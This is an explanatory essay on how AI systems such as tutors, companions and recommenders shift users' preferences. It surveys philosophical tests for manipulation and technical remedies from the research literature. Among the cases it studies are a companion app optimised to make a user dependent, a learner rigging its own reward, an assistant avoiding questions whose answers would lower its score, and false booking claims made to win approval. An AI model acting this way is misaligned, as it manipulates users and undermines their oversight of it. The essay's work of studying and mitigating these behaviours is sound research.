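If all of a person's actual selves are flawed judges, we could imagine an ideal one and use its judgments instead. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed evaluating things as an ideal observer would. He thought such an observer would have to know and perceive everything. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. Under it, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky had humanity as a whole in mind, but the idea also applies to one person. Carroll and colleagues class both proposals as privileged reward with a judge whom nobody can become.

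An ideal version of a person would judge some cases better than any of their real selves. The ambitious Derek may not realise how much he would hate writing. An ideal Derek would know this and could decide whether the poems were worth it. If he still chose poetry, it would be harder to call the result a failure.

But nobody can ask the ideal Derek, so developers would have to estimate his answers from the judgements of ordinary people, who have the same weakness for flattery and clickbait that idealisation is supposed to correct. They would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. Calm reflection seems more contentious than added knowledge, because Derek might lose his ambition if he thought about it calmly for long enough, and it isn't obvious whether he would have become wiser or just less enthusiastic.

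A more practical approach is to help real people reflect. Suppose Alice spends an afternoon with her assistant, working out what she wants to eat from now on. The assistant could show her hundreds of relevant facts, but she has time for about ten. It might pick ten about heart disease, or ten about how often diets fail and how much people enjoy eating with friends. Even if all the facts are true and she stays calm throughout, her conclusions might depend on which ten she sees. Since the wording of a single question can influence a preference that someone is still forming, an afternoon of selected facts could probably have a larger effect.

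Suppose the developers then reward the assistant for how well it serves the conclusions Alice reached on reflection. The assistant can influence those conclusions too, and Alice may be easiest to serve if she concludes that she doesn't mind what she eats. Privileged reward has become a form of final reward, although it relies on preferences that seem more worthy of respect.

A preference can still count if the person had help reaching it, because people have always thought things over with friends, books and priests. It matters more whether the helper gains from a particular answer, and whether another helper would have led to a different one. If Alice reaches much the same view with her assistant, with her sister and with a notebook, the assistant's choice of facts probably made little difference. If she reaches three different views, then "what Alice would want on reflection" doesn't yet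 identify a single preference for a system to serve.

### How much the failures prove

For each objective, Carroll and colleagues give at least one simple case in which it either favours questionable influence or blocks help that someone might reasonably want. One such case is enough to show that an objective can go wrong, but not how often it would do so among real users. The verdicts are also partly a matter of opinion, since the researchers judged each policy desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and invited readers to disagree.

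They also argue that no formula based only on these numbers could always be right. Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, has the same numbers as Bob, so any formula that gets her to exercise also converts Bob. If the system should treat them differently, it needs information that the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues agree that adding this information would work in a toy example, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for a system that has to deal with any subject a user brings up.

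None of this rules out an acceptable compromise. The comparison covers eight objectives, and developers could combine or soften them. ParetoUD would stop a language tutor from sending reminders that mildly annoy a student today, even if she would be very glad of them in a year. A version that allowed small losses to one self for large gains to another would permit the reminders, but developers would need a common scale to judge which losses are small. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because parents, teachers and friends routinely help people whose preferences change, without a theory of which preferences count. They also point out that societies hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would want.

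Some of the missing information may be what people think about being changed. In an example of Pettigrew's, Giang values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to be a little more frivolous, and he knows that spending more evenings with his friend Gail would make him so. If an assistant asked him to rate such an evening, he would give it a low score. An assistant that relied on his ratings would therefore keep him away from Gail, although a friend who had heard him talk about her would tell him to go. The eight objectives use ratings like these, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's preference about how their own preferences change.

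## When influence on a preference is legitimate

Giang's evenings with Gail would change what he wants, and few people would object. Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often as part of the job. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions do it on purpose. Schools, for example, try to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less. If some influence on preferences is wrong, it must be wrong for a more specific reason than that it changed someone.

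Nadia is fourteen and finds mathematics dull. Her parents sign her up for an AI tutor, which starts with puzzles she can solve quickly and then gives her ones that are slightly too hard. A year later, she does number theory for fun. Owen has moved to a new city and downloads an AI companion for someone to talk to in the evenings. It remembers his day, and its messages often say that it missed him. A year later, he turns down invitations to stay in with it, and he gets restless when the app is down.

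Neither preference would have developed without the system, and both people are happy with how they have changed. Most people would still approve of the tutor and worry about the companion. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests that might justify this reaction.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He may have formed a false belief about the grapes, or his tastes may have changed so that the same grapes are now too sour for him. Only the second is a change of preference. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fable a standard example of an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting their wants to what is available or permitted. The fox never decides to change, so Elster distinguishes his case from deliberately training oneself to want something else. Elster also connects adaptive preferences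 to an old dispute about whether people are free when nothing stops them from doing what they want. If they are, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. A woman who grew up where girls leave school at twelve may say she doesn't want to study, and a government that went by her answer would have no reason to open a school. Nussbaum relies instead on a list of capabilities she considers central to any human life, many of which people have long preferred not to grant women.

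One reply is that this woman may not have adapted her preferences at all. Perhaps she would enrol if the nearest school were not two hours away and her family did not need her wages. In that case, she is choosing sensibly among poor options, and a government could discover this by offering better ones.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who will never be a concert pianist and comes to love teaching children the piano doesn't seem to have made a mistake. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He admits that it is hard to say how much reflection this takes, because people can endorse irrational preferences after thinking about them, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too strict.

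Nadia's taste isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, because the tutor gave her more to choose from. Owen's may be, if he has come to care less about friends because he has few chances to meet people. The companion didn't cause that lack of chances, but it may be making it worse, since every invitation he turns down makes the next one less likely. His wants would then be adapting to a narrower life that the companion helped create.

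This seems a reason for concern, although any absorbing interest narrows a life somewhat, and Nadia may have given up swimming. Adaptation can also be the best available response. If a man can't leave his house, his desire for an AI companion might pass Bruckner's test. Nussbaum's argument would still count against a council that cited his contentment as a reason to stop sending visitors.

### Hidden influence

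Other tests concern how the influence works. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known account of manipulation as hidden influence. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), they hold that manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people make them. People who don't notice an influence can't consent to it or resist it. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's related argument that unconscious influence prevents people from correctly understanding why they have the preferences they do.

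*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them, and measures its effects by shifts in belief. These shifts alone can't identify manipulation, because a good lesson also changes what people believe.

Judging influence by covertness alone gives the wrong answer for Nadia and Owen. Nadia doesn't know that the tutor orders its puzzles to build her confidence. Owen has read several articles about companion apps and knows that the messages are meant to bring him back. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence is on average more manipulative, but treats covertness as a proxy that sometimes backfires.

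It may help to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. If the tutor explained why the easy puzzles came first, Nadia probably wouldn't mind and would carry on. If every "I missed you" came with a note that this phrase increases return visits by 4%, Owen might find it less touching. But it might still move him, since people can know how a film manipulates them and still cry.

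On some accounts, influence that bypasses reasoning is objectionable even if no one hides it. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic warnings about smoking often provide no new information, yet don't seem clearly manipulative. True statements can also mislead. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane might tell you about recent crashes, and Owen's companion could mislead him the same way by accurately mentioning that his friend hasn't replied for three days.

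### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each of these has problems, so they don't combine them into a final definition.

| Mark | Meaning | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | Yes, if the reward is later test scores and interested students practise more | Yes, if the reward is return visits |
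| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective | Yes, if it would drop puzzles that stopped working | Yes, if it would drop affectionate messages that stopped working |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Mostly | Less so |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Probably not | Perhaps |

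An incentive to influence people is not a fault in itself. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. The system is designed to have an incentive to influence students, and would be useless without it. Someone could also ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

Intent separates systematic influence from accidents, and it requires no claim that the system has a mind. One test they discuss is whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Engineers could try this on the companion with simulated users who dislike affectionate messages. Philosophers disagree about how much intent is needed for manipulation. Susser and colleagues require that the manipulator mean to influence the person covertly, while Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about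 how to achieve it. A companion trained to increase return visits by whatever works fits Baron's description rather well.

Covertness is also hard to measure. A user may misunderstand the system, and asking users whether it changed them encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues still think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't assent. On this view, the companion is merely persuading Owen, unless something is wrong with his assent. Their definition of coercion also seems too broad, because someone who dislikes a sales pitch can usually walk out.

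Only harm separates the cases as expected, and people disagree about what counts as harm. To show that the companion harmed Owen, we would have to know how he would have spent the year without it. He might have made friends or watched television alone. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots found a difference in how much people wanted AI companionship, but none in their health. If Owen is like them, he may have no measurable problem other than needing the companion, which leaves our original question of whether that need is itself a harm.

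### How the change came about

Ammann (2023) argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept steering Nadia back to her old dislike of mathematics would therefore also be at fault.

Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do, to describe how something came about. A voter can accept that a government won a fair election and still dislike its policies. A change in preferences is hard to judge by its result because it also changes the values the person uses to judge it, so Ammann compares people who reach the same result in different ways. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love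 it too. Both end up loving jazz, so the objection to Elsa's case must be about how she came to love it.

Ammann proposes that the difference is self-determination, including whether a person can slow, stop or redirect the change while it is happening. In a third case, Finley comes to love jazz through a recommender system, much as the music app's listener did. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to change, the company's interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but the case is still very different from that of a cult.

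This test helps with Owen's case, because the attachment that makes him want to stay also makes it harder for him to leave, whereas Nadia can close the tutor and do something else. The test doesn't clearly favour Nadia at the start, though, because her parents signed her up. Schools also make children study all sorts of things, and many adults are grateful for it. Ammann says her account still needs testing against parenting and education.

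Being able to stop isn't always necessary either. A person might reasonably decide to cross a hanging bridge where turning back is dangerous, and Alice asked her assistant to ignore her later requests for the same kind of reason. Ammann acknowledges that the bridge example is a strong one. She also accepts that her standard would rule out some changes with good results, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

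### Endorsing one's own wants

Perhaps the people whose preferences are being influenced should decide whether the influence is legitimate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires about desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. The economist David George applied a similar idea to markets in *Preference Pollution* (2001), arguing that sellers have reason to create wants that people would rather not have.

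A want would then be acceptable if the person is glad to have it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference, such as a vague wish to like opera, shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, such as an intense dislike of it. How a want arose can matter too, since Owen might be content to need company in the evenings and still resent having learned to need it from messages that a business had optimised.

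Nadia and Owen both approve of how they have changed. Owen says the companion is the best thing that ever happened to him. But it has spent a year telling him how special their bond is, so his approval may come from the same source as his need. Asking whether he endorses his approval doesn't help, because the companion could have influenced that too. Tests of endorsement are circular in this way, and final reward has the same problem.

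We can't solve this problem by ignoring every endorsement that an influence helped to produce. The tutor praised Nadia whenever she enjoyed a proof, so we would have to ignore Nadia's approval too, along with most of what people learn to value from their parents.

It is better to ask users about a preference change before it happens, or after they have had a break from its source. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and that a platform could later ask users whether they approve of a change in their preferences. They warn that platforms have a conflict of interest here, and that it might be wrong to respect some meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences.

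Before he downloaded the app, Owen would probably have said that he didn't want to become someone who declines invitations so he can talk to a chatbot. This is good evidence against the companion, but it isn't conclusive, because Nadia at thirteen might have been just as appalled by the idea of doing number theory for fun.

One advantage of a break is that Owen would know what life with the companion is like, but the length of the break matters. In the first week he may miss the companion badly, as some users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, so his answer might mostly reflect withdrawal. After three months he may be calmer, but the break won't have undone what happened to his life during the year. If he has lost touch with his friends, he will still be comparing the companion with evenings alone.

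Another sign that influence may be legitimate is that the preference no longer depends on the system that produced it. During her summer without the tutor, Nadia borrows a book of problems from the library and enjoys it just as much. Owen can get what he wants from only one company, which can raise the price. Dependence on a source isn't always a fault, since friendship also creates a need for a particular person. But a friend usually needs something in return and doesn't test which sentences keep Owen up latest, as the company's engineers do.

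### Wants that are hard to judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of transformative experience explains why Nadia's younger self is a poor judge of number theory. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it and it also changes what they care about. In her best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but no human can know what being one is like, and becoming one may change the person's preferences. Her realistic example is becoming a parent.

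If Paul is right, more information won't always make prior consent adequate. Nadia could read that mathematicians find proofs beautiful without learning what that is like. But Owen can use the same argument to say that his earlier self would have refused only because he had never known such a companion, and that neither his refusal nor his consent then would have been well informed.

Agnes Callard uses the term aspiration for working towards a new value that one doesn't yet understand. An aspirant vaguely senses that something is worth valuing and acts on that sense to see the value better. Callard calls the reasons for doing so proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person can't yet fully grasp. Daniel's concerts are an example, and so is Nadia's fourth month if by then she suspects that there is more to mathematics than marks and asks for harder problems. She is consenting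 to try, since she can't yet judge the love of mathematics she may end up with.

Owen had no such aim. He wanted someone to talk to, and he came to need this particular companion without trying to. Aspiration is therefore some reason to treat the cases differently. But it doesn't apply to the months when Nadia was bored and had no idea what she was missing. If the tutor had waited for her to get some idea of it, she might never have done so.

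A system could ask for consent repeatedly as the person changes. That would let Nadia stop at any point, with a slightly better idea each month of what she was agreeing to. It would protect Owen less, because each time he is asked again, the companion has already changed him a little. Suppose he begins with 10 minutes a day and is always willing to add another 10 the next month. After a year he is at 130 minutes, having agreed to every increase, even if at the start he would have refused anything above 30. Showing him his original answer every month would let him see how far he had moved, though he might reasonably reply that people are allowed to change their minds.

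### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give up the search for the right set of preferences. They propose that a system should instead follow norms suited to its role, as people expect doctors and teachers to do.

This explains much of the reaction to the two cases. A mathematics teacher is supposed to awaken an interest in mathematics and prepare students to manage without her. Therapists usually work towards the day when a client stops coming. Owen's companion fails badly if we hold it to the norms for therapists.

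Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something similar, although they describe it as learning preferences. An annotator usually judges whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so her choice is evidence about a standard and needn't reflect what she would personally enjoy. (In practice her tastes may get in, as the link between length and scores suggests.)

For a general-purpose AI, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant that doesn't claim to be certain about what a person values. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding which option is best. It considers values that may matter more than an immediate request, and it respects other people. It also lets a person's values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them.

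That last requirement brings back the original problem, because someone still has to say which kinds of influence are acceptable and which are manipulation. A role narrows the question, since we know more about what teachers may do than about influence in general. But AI companions are new, and their makers largely define the role. If they define it as that of a devoted partner, part of doing it well is getting users to miss the companion when they are away from it.

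Someone must therefore choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate them, and that each person should receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. They think this is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, because people who want very different things can still share a few rules. Those most exposed to a harm might also get more say in judging it, which for AI companions could mean former heavy users and their families.

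If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically agree on, or letting each party run its own system where this places little burden on others. Neither suggestion helps much with Owen. The first requires us to decide whether the hypothetical agreement is with Owen before or after he started using the companion. The second leaves the matter to Owen and the company, since the companion mostly affects him, but his agreement is what we were unsure about.

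A public negotiation would at least include people who don't use AI companions. But their views may shift too, as participants' views of chatbot friendship did during Google DeepMind's five-day trial. If ordinary use makes people more accepting, a panel that meets after ten years of widespread companion use might allow more than a panel would today, and its members could believe they had thought the matter through.

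## Ways to limit or direct a system's influence

Even if people agreed on which kinds of influence an AI companion may use, engineers would still have to build one that complied. Some simple methods have known gaps. A short optimisation horizon removes many incentives to change users but still rewards clickbait. A rule that no version of the person may end up worse off often permits only inaction. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data only partly stopped models from manipulating people. Researchers have also tried to predict a system's influence before release, remove its reward for influence, cap the influence, or build in uncertainty about what people want. Several of these methods require estimating how a person's preferences would have developed otherwise, which nobody can observe directly.

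### Predicting the shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing a new recommender on a model of its users. Developers start with old logs of what the platform offered people and what those people picked. The logs don't record preferences, so the developers have to assume a formula that links preferences to choices, then train a neural network to infer the preferences that best explain each person's next pick.

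The network can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that no real user has used. It estimates a user's current preferences, the new recommender offers items, and the simulated user picks one. The simulation adds the pick to the user's history and repeats the cycle to forecast how the user's preferences would change.

Developers compare this forecast with "safe shifts", changes they have some reason to trust. The researchers suggest using either no change at all or the change that random recommendations would cause, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The difference is how much the user values her picks minus how much she would value the same picks with the safe preferences. For example, if the safe shift is no change and a listener's affinity for jazz has risen from 0.80 to 0.98, the next jazz track adds 0.18 to the difference, because she would have valued it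 at only 0.80 with her initial taste.

Developers can also train the recommender to keep the difference small. It then maximises a sum for each pick:

score = value to her now + value by her initial preferences + value by her preferences under random recommendations

The researchers tested this on simulated users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives average totals over ten steps.

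| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender did best when judged by users' current preferences, but its picks had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but lowered the engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this drop as slight, though a company might disagree.

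These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained on the learned model instead. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the unpenalised recommender. Its estimate of the value of that recommender's picks, based on the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, was 1.48, when the true figure was -1.83. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

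The penalised system did well on measures it had trained on, so the results mainly show that the training works. It is less clear how well those measures capture harm. A random feed also changes people, for instance by making them familiar with whatever is most common in the catalogue. The penalty would also apply to Nadia's tutor, because random puzzles would probably not have led her to number theory. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. On a real platform, developers could check the model's predictions of users' choices but never its estimates of the preferences behind them.

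### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty requires developers to decide how bad each change is. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid this decision. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method gives the system no credit for reward that it gains by way of the delicate part:

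value of an action = expected reward if the delicate part develops as it would under a default action

The action keeps its usual effects on everything else. In the researchers' example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary learning algorithm trains the robot to push the person into the river and take the short way.

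With a path-specific objective, the robot evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path. It gains nothing by pushing the person, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way because the path is clear, and it has no reason to help the person out. A music app with this objective could adapt to a listener who got into jazz through a friend, but it would gain nothing by planning to get her into jazz itself. A system with this objective would also leave Bob alone, because it would evaluate its plans as if he never became a believer.

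The researchers tried the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But the drift didn't stop, because these simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Rotating learners between environments, as Krueger and colleagues had suggested, slowed the drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommender more accurate.

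The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right way but doesn't break when used as a mallet. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. Musical taste may be less stable, since an app that only follows a user's taste can still narrow it.

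The calculation also requires the number of clicks a listener would give after weeks of recommendations if her tastes had developed as they would have without them. These two conditions never occur together. Experiments alone can't provide this number beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

### Learning that the learner can't steer

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may have a reason to learn one that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the parent names. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent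 to ask.

Researchers have defined two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if no plan the system follows can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the system's actions can only reveal facts that already determine the reward function. Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence the result, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents would disagree. If the parents always agree, that choice makes no difference and the process is uninfluenceable.

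Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the goal depends on what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, a system told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could easily exploit the instruction by writing in the envelope itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to maximise what the person would have written had the system stayed off.

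Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a learner could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. For the counterfactual learner, the right career was the one the mother would have named. Each move reduced the learner's reward by 0.1.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner did | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
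|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Took the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying case for an assistant. The ordinary learner could predict the answer "doctor", and it scored better by its own measure if it never received that answer. An assistant in the same position might avoid asking Alice whether she still wants to eat well.

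Uninfluenceable learning, however, would require developers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking, and users could no longer freely correct how the system learns. This is because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. The method also assumes that there is a fact about what Alice would have said without the assistant. If she forms her preference while answering, what she would have said may depend on who else asked her, and how.

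It doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Like natural-shift reward, it could still favour pushing Derek into poetry.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change people and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(expected preferences under π, expected preferences under π₀)

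Here d is some measure of distance. The sum of these gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ.

Suppose 20% of the tracks a listener chose for herself would be jazz without the app. With the app, the share is 22% in the first week, then 24%, 26% and 28% in the next three. The gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points, which add up to 20. If the limit on each week's gap is 5 points and the budget for their total is 15, the app exceeds the limit in the third week and the budget in the fourth.

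Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. An app that moved the listener to 25% in one week and kept her there would never break a limit of 5, while one that moved her by one point a week would break it in the sixth week. To control speed, the limit would have to apply to how much the gap grows each week. Comparing averages is also a problem, because a system with an even chance of moving her 10 points towards jazz or 10 points away would have no measured influence.

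The baseline matters at least as much as the formula. Nadia's AI tutor has used up a large budget compared with having no tutor, but it may have used very little compared with a good human tutor, which Kanwal and Tran suggest as a possible standard in education. They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

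Preferences are also hard to measure because nobody can see them. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in a fixed situation. For music, that could mean offering everyone the same unfamiliar tracks outside the app. Such a test is much harder to design for a preference like Owen's, because researchers who staged an invitation from a friend would learn little about how he responds to real ones.

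Kanwal and Tran add a separate rule that a system must not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. This rule would stop a system from persuading Bob with false claims even if it had plenty of budget left. They present the scheme as a sketch, report no experiment, and recommend no values for B or δ.

### Systems that stay unsure

Another approach is to build a system that is uncertain about what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes assistance games in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot has to infer it from what the person does.

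An assistant that is uncertain about what a user wants has a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice wants a burger for dinner and a 40% chance that she wants a salad. The right dinner is worth 10, the wrong one is worth -10, and asking subtracts 1. Ordering the burger is worth 2 on average, while asking first is worth 9. Once the assistant is more than 95% sure, it does better by ordering without asking, so whether it asks when it should depends on how accurately it estimates its own uncertainty.

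*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on what the person wants rather than on her feedback. For example, an assistant that falsely claimed to have made a booking would get a thumbs-up but no reward. The paper envisions training language models this way instead of with RLHF. This would require a good model of how people respond to an assistant, but earlier work often modeled people with artificial planners, which can behave quite differently from real people.

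The argument about deception depends on the assistant being unable to influence the reward. If the assistant can change what Alice wants, maximising what she wants at each moment is the real-time objective that favours converting Bob. The original game rules this out by making preferences static. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the person knows the objective.

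When a system serves several people, they may mislead it to get their own way. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies whether people do this less if they have to live with the bad choices they make to mislead it.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

People often don't know what they like until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Each round, she suggests an option, the robot accepts it or substitutes another, and she experiences the result. The robot observes her suggestions but not how much she enjoys the results.

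A robot that assumes a person already knows her tastes can keep her from finding what she likes best. A woman might try a café's soup once, on a day when it is unusually bad, and go back to sandwiches. If her assistant always orders what she has requested most often, it will order sandwiches forever, even if she would usually have preferred the soup. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person most often suggests whichever option has the best record so far. The robot has her keep trying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise follows her most common suggestion.

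They also simulated people who learn in different ways, over 50 rounds with four options. Each round ended in success or failure, and the table shows how many successes the robot added or took away.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best record so far | +2.13 | -3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | -1.97 |
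| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | -0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | -0.71 | -1.50 |

Repeating a choice after a success and switching after a failure is a poor strategy for someone acting alone. It works well when she makes suggestions to a robot, because each one shows the robot whether she liked the last result. A simulated person using this strategy with the robot's help did almost as well as the best unassisted learner.

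The model covers someone discovering a preference, as in Plott's account, but not someone forming one. It assumes that how good soup is for her doesn't depend on how often she has eaten it. If each bowl made her like soup more, the robot's experiments would help create the preference they were meant to find. The robot would treat her later requests for soup as a good sign whether she had discovered the preference or formed it. Real people may also learn in ways that none of these strategies describe, and a robot with the wrong model can leave them worse off than having no robot.

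### Changing what the system counts

Platforms can also keep their algorithms and change what they count as success. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow (2021) explained that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It also trains a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would give. This should help with clips that people keep watching but wouldn't rate highly.

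*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking Twitter posts by engagement with ranking them by what users said they wanted to see. The engagement-based feed showed people more angry and partisan posts than a chronological one, and people didn't prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers reordered posts by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility towards the other party fell, but the new order may also have favoured posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Because the researchers reordered posts that participants had already rated, the study can't show how a year of such a feed would change anyone's tastes.

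User controls let people state a goal directly, but they help only if the system acts on it. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla recruited over 20,000 volunteers who rejected YouTube videos through a browser extension. Some volunteers unknowingly had a button that sent nothing to YouTube. Compared with this group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

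Better signals mostly address the gap between what people do and what they currently want. They do less about preferences the system has already changed. Owen would give his companion five stars tonight and probably next month as well. A rating after a break, or a comparison with the limit he set before downloading the app, would be more informative, but the company would have to be willing to act on the answer even if doing so lowered usage.

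### What European law requires

Companies may not give up engagement voluntarily. Two European Union laws are relevant, but both leave a lot to interpretation.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that violate them have been liable for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,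 whichever is higher. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement.

Owen would have trouble using this ban because he knew what the companion's messages were for, and he would have to show what he would have decided without them, which is the baseline problem again. The law also concerns decisions and behaviour, while any complaint he had would be about what he has come to want. The Act's preamble does mention harm that builds up over time, so a slow change isn't automatically outside its scope.

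The Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems more directly. Online platforms must explain the "main parameters" of their recommendations and any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling". They must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' mental wellbeing, and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties apply to services that distribute users' content to the public, so they don't easily cover a private conversation with an assistant.

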